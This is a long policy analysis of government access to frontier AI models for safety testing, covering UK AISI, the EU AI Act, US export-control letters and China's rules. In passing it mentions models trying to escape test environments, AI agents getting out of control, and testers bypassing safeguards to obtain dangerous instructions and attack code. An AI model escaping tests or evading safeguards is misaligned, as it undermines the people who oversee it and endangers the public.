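Poor security at one tester can lead a developer to suspend access for the others. Anthropic stopped all outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks that summer, after separate incidents that it blamed on a badly configured third-party test environment. It announced on 31 August that it had resumed them, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The next day it launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI early access, and it gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report cited in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it withheld access because of the July incident, the White House's request or something else.

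Anthropic's new safeguards could make it harder to keep tests secret. The company built a filter that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The filter blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It has to monitor the model's actions during the test, and the person who responds to an alert will probably see part of the test too. If the test ran in an enclave, the developer couldn't watch it, so the filter would have to run inside the enclave and send out an alert with no details of the test. The institute would then have to investigate the problem, and the developer would have to trust it to do so properly.

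## Can a government insist on testing a foreign model, and can the developer's government prevent it?

A government can insist on testing a foreign model by making the test a condition of sale in its country, so that the developer has to cooperate or give up that market. The developer's home government can step in earlier, by forbidding the company to give foreigners access or by asking it not to. The European Union has the strongest legal power to insist on a test. The United States showed in 2026 that it could stop one at very short notice.

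### The European Union's power to evaluate models

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 92 allows the AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, to evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is following the rules. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger from the most capable models that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

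A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office has been able to run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines since 2 August 2026, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026). The Commission can also take a model off the market, as its spokesman said on 11 September after several incidents in which AI agents had got out of control (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

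So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August.) Some requests were about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received the safety questions, though they reportedly include developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model under Article 92, but there is no public record of such an evaluation yet.

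The AI Office may also find it hard to carry out a good evaluation, and a legal right of access doesn't help much if testers can't get the model to show its full ability. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. The unit is much smaller than UK AISI. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Until the environments are ready, the Commission will probably rely on hired experts for the harder tests.

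Another weakness is that the AI Office can insist on access much more easily once a model is on sale in the EU, when attackers may have it too. The Act expects developers of the most capable models to assess the risks before release, but it largely exempts research and testing on models not yet on the market. The AI Office can still ask for early access in its talks with a developer, and a company that expects years of supervision has some reason to agree.

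### Britain's plans

UK AISI has no legal right to test any model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee's MPs warned that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor any action if the institute and the developer disagree about whether a model is safe.

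Such a disagreement may already have happened. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, a peer said UK AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have yielded instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models regardless. The peer asked for a power to delay such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models but said existing regulators were best placed to deal with the risks in their own sectors.

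The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the bill would create a regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, and delay or ban a model's deployment. Keeping the two bodies separate seems wise, since developers have given UK AISI prototypes and details of their safeguards partly because it can't punish them for what it finds.

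The government has not adopted the plan. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in August that Britain might legislate if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. In October he promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. His most concrete proposal was to amend a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* describes amendments on reporting and reviewing serious AI incidents. These amendments would not entitle UK AISI to access to a model.

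Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has concentrated on an international agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI that he wants the G20 to sign during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four principles would be that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. If the United States signed, the compact could give foreign testers a better claim to access than any British law. But President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

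### China's filing rules

China requires companies to carry out a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. The requirement is in its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The company must also file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. During an inspection, it must explain its training data and give the regulator technical help.

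A 2024 technical standard for the assessment requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks. The company draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The company must also prepare a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample. Most of the 31 risks concern forbidden political content, discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, so a model that is very good at hacking could still pass easily.

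The rules also cover services that foreign companies offer to the Chinese public, and the regulator can have a service blocked if it doesn't comply. They don't cover research or products that the public in China can't use. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so Chinese officials have not been able to use these rules to test those models.

### What happens if the developer stays out

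| Government | What it can require now | If the developer stays out of its market |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Documents, access for an evaluation, corrections, withdrawal from the market | It can ask for voluntary access, but has no model on sale to act on |
| Britain | Nothing specific to AI models; UK AISI relies on agreements | The same voluntary requests as now; a new law would add little |
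| China | An assessment and filing before many public services can launch | It can block the service, but can't make the company submit to a test |

A government's power to insist on a test therefore depends on how much the developer wants to sell in that government's market. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, including €4 billion from the EU. Refusing an evaluation could cost it a fine of up to €600 million and, if the Commission then withdrew the model, much of the €4 billion a year. Cooperating would take some staff time and carry some risk of a leak, so the developer would probably cooperate. If it earned only €100 million a year in a smaller country, it might reasonably prefer to leave, especially if it expected 20 other countries to demand their own tests.

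A developer can also keep one version of a model out of a market while selling another there. Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model in September 2026. It offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations and Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, to a wider public, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. The EU can't easily demand access to Mythos 5.1, because nobody is selling it there. But if Fable 5.1 is on sale in the EU, the AI Office could ask for access to it with the extra safeguards switched off, which might reveal most of what Mythos 5.1 can do. Anthropic could object that the AI Office was asking for a different product, and nobody has yet tested how far Article 92 goes.

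### The American letters of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump ordered US officials to create a voluntary process through which developers could share new models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* says the order ruled out turning this into a licensing regime. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days.

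Ten days later, the Commerce Department did require a licence, but only from Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company on 12 June that it needed one before giving any foreigner, even one of its own employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find unknown software flaws and write attack code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough.

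The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. American officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, however, an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Anthropic maintained that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The government had not published the letter or its reasons, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right or tell why it had singled out Anthropic.

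The letter gave allied testers no special status. UK AISI had tested both models before their launch, but it would have needed a licence to continue. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption did not cover Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. Chatham House pointed out that all the organisations that regained access to Mythos were American. So a foreign engineer at one of them could use the model again, but a British government tester apparently still could not.

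OpenAI received no letter, but it faced a similar restriction when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, calling the limit a short-term step while officials worked out the process the June order had promised.

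The Commerce Department withdrew its restrictions on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide the next day, and Anthropic began working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to foreign partners. UK AISI was running cyber tests on Mythos 5 again by late July.

The US government kept some control after the letters lapsed. In August it met technology companies to agree on a security review that would cover only new closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). It also began approving which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for restricted models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that the White House called this voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

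### Is using a model through an API an export?

Sending model weights to London looks like an ordinary export. When a British tester uses an API, the weights stay in the United States, but the June letter treated this access as an export too. If that is legally correct, the Commerce Department can require a licence for almost any foreign test of a closed American model.

American export law covers goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner in California, the law can treat that as an export to the foreigner's country. The letter therefore depended on the claims that the models were controlled technology and that letting someone use them through an API "released" that technology to that person.

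Mayer Brown, a law firm, considered both claims new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them source code or technology, was not an export. Companies have relied on that advice ever since, and it is still on the department's website. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department does not already have it.

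The letter had other weak points. It did not identify a controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use. It also relied partly on a rule meant to keep technology away from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials could plausibly argue that those services would want a model that writes attack code, but they would find it much harder to justify using the same rule to require a licence for a Canadian lawyer or a British government tester.

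The government's best argument is probably about what the model produces, since a user who asks for working attack code and gets it has received something more specific than ordinary software access. Mayer Brown suggested that the department might have been trying to control dangerous outputs rather than AI models in general. That narrower theory would be a particular problem for safety institutes, because they deliberately ask for dangerous outputs, often with the safeguards switched off. They would need an explicit exemption even if someone using the model to summarise contracts did not.

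A court may never settle the question. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department then lifted the restrictions, which may have left the court with little to decide. Even if the customer had won, the government could have asked Congress for a new law or restricted exports of the model weights themselves. The Biden administration issued such a rule in January 2025 for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May.

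### The dispute over UK AISI's access

Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, was the first Anthropic model that UK AISI didn't get to test early. According to The Indian Express, Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had been clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retold a Financial Times report, said the suspicion was unconfirmed. Anthropic had said only that it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad.

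There is better evidence for a White House request later that month that Anthropic and OpenAI hold new models back from UK AISI. Politico reported the request on 24 September and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard. Neither company confirmed it, and British ministers never publicly acknowledged a wider loss of access.

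According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official defended the request to Politico by saying that American systems needed to be secured first, that the companies were American, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The last claim seems slightly inconsistent with the case of GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI had tested before its release only a month earlier. The Americans may have finished with Astra first, or they may have applied the policy less strictly than the official suggested.

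The American reason has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in common software, each additional tester raises the risk of a leak before anyone has fixed them. UK AISI's accident with test agents in July would have made that worry more credible, although the official didn't mention it.

The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone. This is a good argument against a long delay, because British hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, but a weaker one against a review of a few days, which would do Britain little harm. But if a developer hands over its model 30 days before release and the American review takes three weeks, UK AISI has nine days left, including a weekend. That isn't enough for the ten-working-day test in the invented example above, let alone for repairs.

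This time White House officials made a request, and at least one company seems to have complied without an export order. Both companies had known since June that the government could cut off foreign customers' access to a model overnight, so they had good reason to treat the request as more than advice. A request also leaves nothing for a court to review, and the government can withdraw it without admitting anything.

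It did so within about three weeks. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times, and Narayan confirmed the next day that testing was under way. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit. Neither government has published any terms.

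The public record of what UK AISI lost and kept in these months is patchy:

| Model | UK AISI's access |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Tested both before their launch in June; access stopped on 12 June; testing Mythos 5 again by late July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Testing it in July, after OpenAI's restricted launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release, in late August |
| Mythos 5.1 | No early access; no public confirmation of access since |
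| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld before their launch on 22 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Testing confirmed on 12 October |

The institute certainly lost early access to Mythos 5.1, one of the most capable models for cybersecurity and biology, two of the subjects it most wants to study. It probably also lost the chance to test three other models before release. But De Zoete told the MPs that it still received some of the world's most capable models early, including ones that represented a jump in ability for the whole industry. Narayan's statement in October did not list all the models under test, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

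### If two governments give opposite orders

No government has yet demanded a test that another has forbidden. The EU's powers began a month after the June letters ended, and Britain had no power to demand one in September. But the AI Office could order an evaluation of an American model while the Commerce Department refuses a licence for it.

The outcome would depend on where the model was already on sale. If Washington lets a developer sell a model to millions of Europeans, it can't credibly claim that ordinary API access for 36 officials in Brussels is dangerous. It could more reasonably object to the developer handing over the weights or a version without safeguards. If it blocked both, the AI Office could test the model's safeguards but not its full capabilities.

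If the US government bans all foreign access, the developer can't obey both governments. The Commission could fine it or order the model off the European market, but the American ban would already have removed the model. A determined home government can therefore prevent the test, and the foreign government can at most make this expensive for the developer. That pressure may still help, because a developer facing a large loss of European sales would have a strong reason to ask the US government for an exemption, and the US government may listen to it more readily than to the Commission.

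A ban would be easier to maintain if it applied only to unreleased models, because the developer would lose no sales, European customers would notice nothing, and the AI Office would have little to enforce until release. The September request worked roughly this way. Market power therefore helps foreign governments least with pre-release testing, where the results would be most useful.

### What dependent states can do

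Countries without a frontier developer are in a weak position. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) examined this position after the June letters in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries "dependent states". The two producers control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and all 50 top-ranked models come from them. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a producer can now cut off access within days and without warning, even to its allies.

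They don't think most countries can escape by building their own frontier models. A single training run may cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and the leading developers' spending keeps growing. They recommend a mix of cheaper measures instead, such as using at least two suppliers, storing the weights of good open-weight models, keeping enough computers in the country to run them, and sharing facilities with neighbours. They estimate that a national capacity for testing models, including staff, would cost tens of millions of dollars a year.

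This is sensible advice for a hospital or a bank that needs a working model. If a bank loses Mythos, it can do much of its work with a weaker open-weight model. The advice is less useful to a safety institute, which can't learn what Mythos does by testing a different model. Britain already has the testing capacity that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend, but in September it had the staff and tests ready and didn't have the model.

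They conclude that Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic. They want dependent states to negotiate lasting guarantees of access, as those states do for energy and defence supplies. Producers would publish their criteria for restricting a model, consult allies beforehand, make exceptions for them and offer some remedy if access stopped. Dependent states could bargain with what they have, as the Netherlands could with ASML, whose machines the world's advanced chipmakers need.

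For safety testing, a fairly small guarantee might be enough. The letter of 26 June already exempted named organisations and their foreign staff from the licence requirement. A similar standing exemption could name a few foreign institutes, say which versions of a model they may use, and set security conditions. It could also set a deadline for the American review, so that giving Americans access first didn't end up excluding foreign institutes. The United States would give up little, since it could still remove an institute that broke the conditions.

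Woodward and Rogoyski argue against treating June as an aberration, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works. They also consider the objection that the government restored access within weeks and that American companies lose business whenever it cuts foreigners off. The September request partly supports their argument, because the White House restricted foreign access again within three months, though it used a milder method and targeted testers instead of all customers. But the quick reversals in June and October suggest that pressure from companies and allies also works.

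A written guarantee might not be enough, because a producer can break it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe had been allied with the United States for decades but still built its own system, Galileo, because it could never be quite sure of American promises. Galileo does the same job as GPS, but a European frontier model, however good, would not show testers what an American one can do.

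## Why might China refuse to have its companies tested by foreign-overseen institutes?

There is no public record of a foreign government asking China to let an outside institute test an unreleased Chinese model, or of China refusing. That China would refuse is therefore a prediction, but a fairly safe one if the institute answers to the US government. Contacts so far have been more limited. *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* (Elmgren and Guest) reports that the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance hosted UK AISI for a meeting in October 2024. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that Singapore has worked on adversarial testing with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory.

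The question has seldom come up because many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign institutes can download and test them. An institute needs permission only to test closed or unreleased models, or to get details of how a developer trained a model.

Either the company or the government could refuse, and they might disagree. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues heard that Chinese developers mostly treat safety as a matter of following the rules, which they already find burdensome (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). But a growing share of these developers' revenue comes from abroad, where a good result from a respected institute could help them sell. The government is likely to worry more about national security, and it has a direct say in at least one company, DeepSeek, which is now partly state-owned.

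### Secrets and weaknesses

Any developer worries that testers will leak its methods, but a Chinese developer also has to worry that details of its training could be used as evidence against it. In July 2026 a White House official alleged that Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on the answers of Anthropic's Fable 5 and had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot denies copying Fable and credits its own changes to the model's design, according to The Insider's *Китайские власти пообещали ответные меры на угрозы США наказать разработчиков Kimi K3*. A tester who asked how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 would be asking about these allegations.

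Moonshot is unlikely to be the only company with this problem. Graylin and colleagues reported that training the best Chinese models still depends largely on Nvidia-class hardware that developers access through partners abroad. In November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies using AI chips remotely. CAISI is part of the same department, which also restricts exports to organisations on its Entity List. A Chinese company could reasonably fear that anything it told the testers would reach the officials who decide on sanctions.

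Test results can also reveal weaknesses in the model. Suppose a foreign institute finds a way to hijack agents that run on Alibaba's Qwen, one of the most widely used models in China. The institute could report the flaw to Alibaba, or its government could keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. CAISI's mandate includes coordinating with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST. Sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were already deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026).

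For open-weight models, a refusal would protect very little. Foreign intelligence agencies can already download the models and look for flaws, and turning away testers would only make the developer less likely to hear about those flaws. For closed models, the developer could limit what testers learn by giving them access through an API or a secure enclave in China and declining to answer questions about chips and training data.

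That would protect the weights fairly well, but it would not keep the model's flaws secret, since the purpose of the test is to find them. The institute could promise to report every flaw to the developer, but China would have no good way to check that it had. This seems a sound reason to refuse a cyber test by an institute with close ties to a rival's intelligence services, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a test of whether a model gives novices dangerous chemistry advice.

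### Standards written around American firms

Some Chinese experts object to the tests themselves. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, made this objection in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos. Dong accepts that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks.

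Someone has to decide which models are dangerous and what counts as safe enough, and Dong argues that American institutions now write most of those standards with American companies' products in mind. Outsiders often can't tell whether the developer assessed its own model or an institute took part. Access to the most capable models then depends more on which geopolitical camp an organisation belongs to than on its safety record. Dong concludes that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have also become tools of industrial policy that protect certain companies and make export controls look respectable. To Beijing, an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models is therefore hard to separate from those companies' interests.

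The events of 2026 support the point about access, since only American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 when Washington first loosened its June restrictions. CAISI's mandate also includes ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, which makes it harder to see CAISI as a neutral tester.

The idea that the tests protect American companies has less support. American and British testers have found many flaws in American models and published some of them. A developer's nationality also has little effect on a test of whether a model can break into a practice server.

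CAISI scored DeepSeek's models partly on how often they repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, while Chinese rules require developers to keep forbidden political content out of their models' answers. A Chinese developer would find it very hard to satisfy both governments, so any shared test would have to leave out political content.

China also uses standards to help its own companies. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, gave the example of telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations pushed through the ITU, a UN agency, and that China then enforced on foreign companies operating in China. They considered such misuse the exception. Writing the tests together could ease both countries' suspicions, but China has never belonged to the Network and so had no vote on its guidance.

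### How American officials have used results and accusations

CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, comparing them with four American ones. In NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, commerce secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He also said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

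Some of CAISI's findings were ordinary safety results that anyone building a product on DeepSeek would want to know, such as how easily an attacker could hijack an agent running on it. But CAISI also compared the models' cost and popularity, which have nothing to do with safety, and Lutnick used the report to advertise American products. A Chinese official who read the announcement would have good reason to expect the same treatment for the next model.

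A high score could also cause trouble for a Chinese developer. *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm*, a July 2026 editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, suggested that talk of China defeating the United States in AI might be a pretext for tighter chip embargoes. By that reasoning, a good result on a hacking test would be used to argue for cutting off the developer's chips, while a bad one would be treated as proof of Chinese inferiority.

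American officials have also threatened to punish Chinese developers for distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. The technique is common and often legitimate, but the leading American companies forbid competitors to use their models this way. After the White House accused Moonshot of distillation in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face sanctions or blacklisting. Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*, reported that a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman objected to "politicizing and instrumentalizing" technology. China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of AI "hegemony" and promised countermeasures if Washington harmed Chinese interests.

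The dispute grew in September, when the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies believed the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, said she hadn't read the reports but asked the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

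Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but the government isn't the only one alleging copying. Anthropic announced in February that it had traced more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, many of them made through fake accounts. The government has now accused most of China's leading developers, and its institute might want to test their models. Testers with good access could look for signs of copying, whether or not that was the stated purpose.

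On 20 November, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies were already under orders not to use DeepSeek.

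The chairmen also warned that Chinese models might acquire functions that conventional security evaluations would miss. If Congress accepts that, a Chinese developer can't dispel suspicion by passing a test. A better safety score also wouldn't remove the geopolitical risk of using Chinese models. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported that the coding company Cursor, which built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

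A Chinese company has more to lose in the American market from a bad result than it can gain from a good one. If, for example, a good result brought it $10 million in new American sales and a bad one cost it $100 million, it would need about a 91 percent chance of a good result to break even. Testing looks more worthwhile in countries that aren't considering a ban, where a good result might win more customers.

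The best reply to this objection is that refusing doesn't prevent testing or a ban. CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's help to test its models, and Congress can ban a model that nobody has tested. A developer that cooperates can point out a badly configured copy of its model or an unfair comparison before the institute publishes its results. But an institute can't promise that its own government will use those results fairly, and Lutnick could have made the same remarks however careful CAISI's report had been.

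### Authority and equal access

Accepting inspection could also look like accepting someone else's authority. Elmgren and Guest argued in 2024 that China might hesitate even to create a safety institute, because it would be copying a British and American idea to join a Western-led club. Inspection by a member of that club would presumably be harder to accept. The Global Times editorial showed similar pride in saying that the value of Chinese AI "needs no definition from others", although it was about praise rather than testing.

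China prefers to work through the United Nations and has begun to build its own institutions. It is more comfortable hosting an international body than being inspected by one. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and has no major Western democracy among its founders. Its programme so far covers training and infrastructure for developing countries, so it isn't a substitute for a testing body.

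China would give up less control by agreeing to voluntary tests than this objection implies. American companies have accepted British testing for years and still decided for themselves when to release their models. China also applies its own filing rules to foreign AI services, so it already accepts that a country may check what companies offer to its people. But that principle doesn't cover an unreleased model in Beijing, and China could fairly say that no foreign government has a right to check it.

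China would also want something in return for access to its closed and unreleased models, which is one of the few things it still has to trade. American testers can already download China's best open-weight models, while OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China. Graylin and colleagues met Chinese experts who were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement.

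One possible reply is that a good test helps the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed serious flaws that British and American testers found, and Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that a shortage of computing power leaves them with fewer resources for safety testing. Free help from experts might appeal to their engineers. It probably wouldn't satisfy the Chinese government, which worries about what Mythos could do to Chinese systems and would learn nothing about that from a test of Qwen. The objection that China would get too little in return seems the hardest to answer, because the United States hasn't publicly offered it access to closed American models.

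### How China could stop a test

China has been preparing legal ways to control who uses its models. In the month before 8 July 2026, officials led by the Commerce Ministry met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The talks covered closed and more open models, including some not yet released. Officials also discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, one source told Reuters. If that became law, an engineer who explained a training method to a foreign tester without permission might be prosecuted.

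A group of Chinese legal experts suggested a tiered system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file paperwork, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China or off the market.

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology formally proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. The public could comment until 15 November. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the controls would not apply to foreigners who use a model through an API, a website or an app, even if the model is on the list. Companies would need a licence to transfer the underlying technology or run it on servers abroad, but would get one automatically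 for open-source releases.

If that explanation is right, the draft would affect foreign testers roughly as follows:

| What the foreign institute wants | Likely treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| To use a public API | Not covered |
| To download an open-weight model | Allowed, under an automatic licence for the release |
| To use a private API for an unreleased model, with safeguards off | Unclear |
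| To run a closed model on its own computers | The developer needs a licence |
| To learn how the developer trained the model | Probably needs a licence if the method is on the list |

The Chinese draft seems to make an exception for API access, which the American letter of June restricted. But the exception is reported in a social media account's summary, which was meant to reassure ordinary customers. Officials might not extend it to an API that gave a foreign government a model without its safeguards, especially since the July talks covered unreleased models.

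The draft would also make testing easier in China than abroad. A secure enclave in Shanghai would keep the weights in the country, so the developer would have a good argument that it wasn't exporting anything. An enclave in Singapore would need a licence. But Beijing doesn't need an export rule to prevent a test. The White House prevented one in September with a request, and Chinese companies have at least as much reason to do what their government asks.

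### Who could a foreign institute work with in China?

Even if China were willing to have its companies tested, it would still have to decide who should deal with the testers. China attended the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and signed its declaration. It also attended the Seoul summit in 2024 but didn't sign the statement that proposed a network of institutes. It wasn't invited when the Network first met in San Francisco that November, though a few Chinese scientists joined some of the meetings.

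China's lack of a national institute at the time can't fully explain its absence, because Kenya and Australia also lacked one and were invited. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) considered two other explanations. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then being left out. Nobody has confirmed either explanation.

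In February 2025 China presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition of eight existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad and advise the government. It had no visible staff or budget of its own, its website was only in English, and its telephone number belonged to Tsinghua.

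CnAISDA can arrange meetings and put foreign testers in touch with the right scientists, but it doesn't test models, and there is no sign that it can make a company provide one. The government supports it, but their exact relationship is unclear, so a foreign institute couldn't be sure that a promise from CnAISDA would bind anyone. American testers would have a further difficulty because BAAI is on the Entity List.

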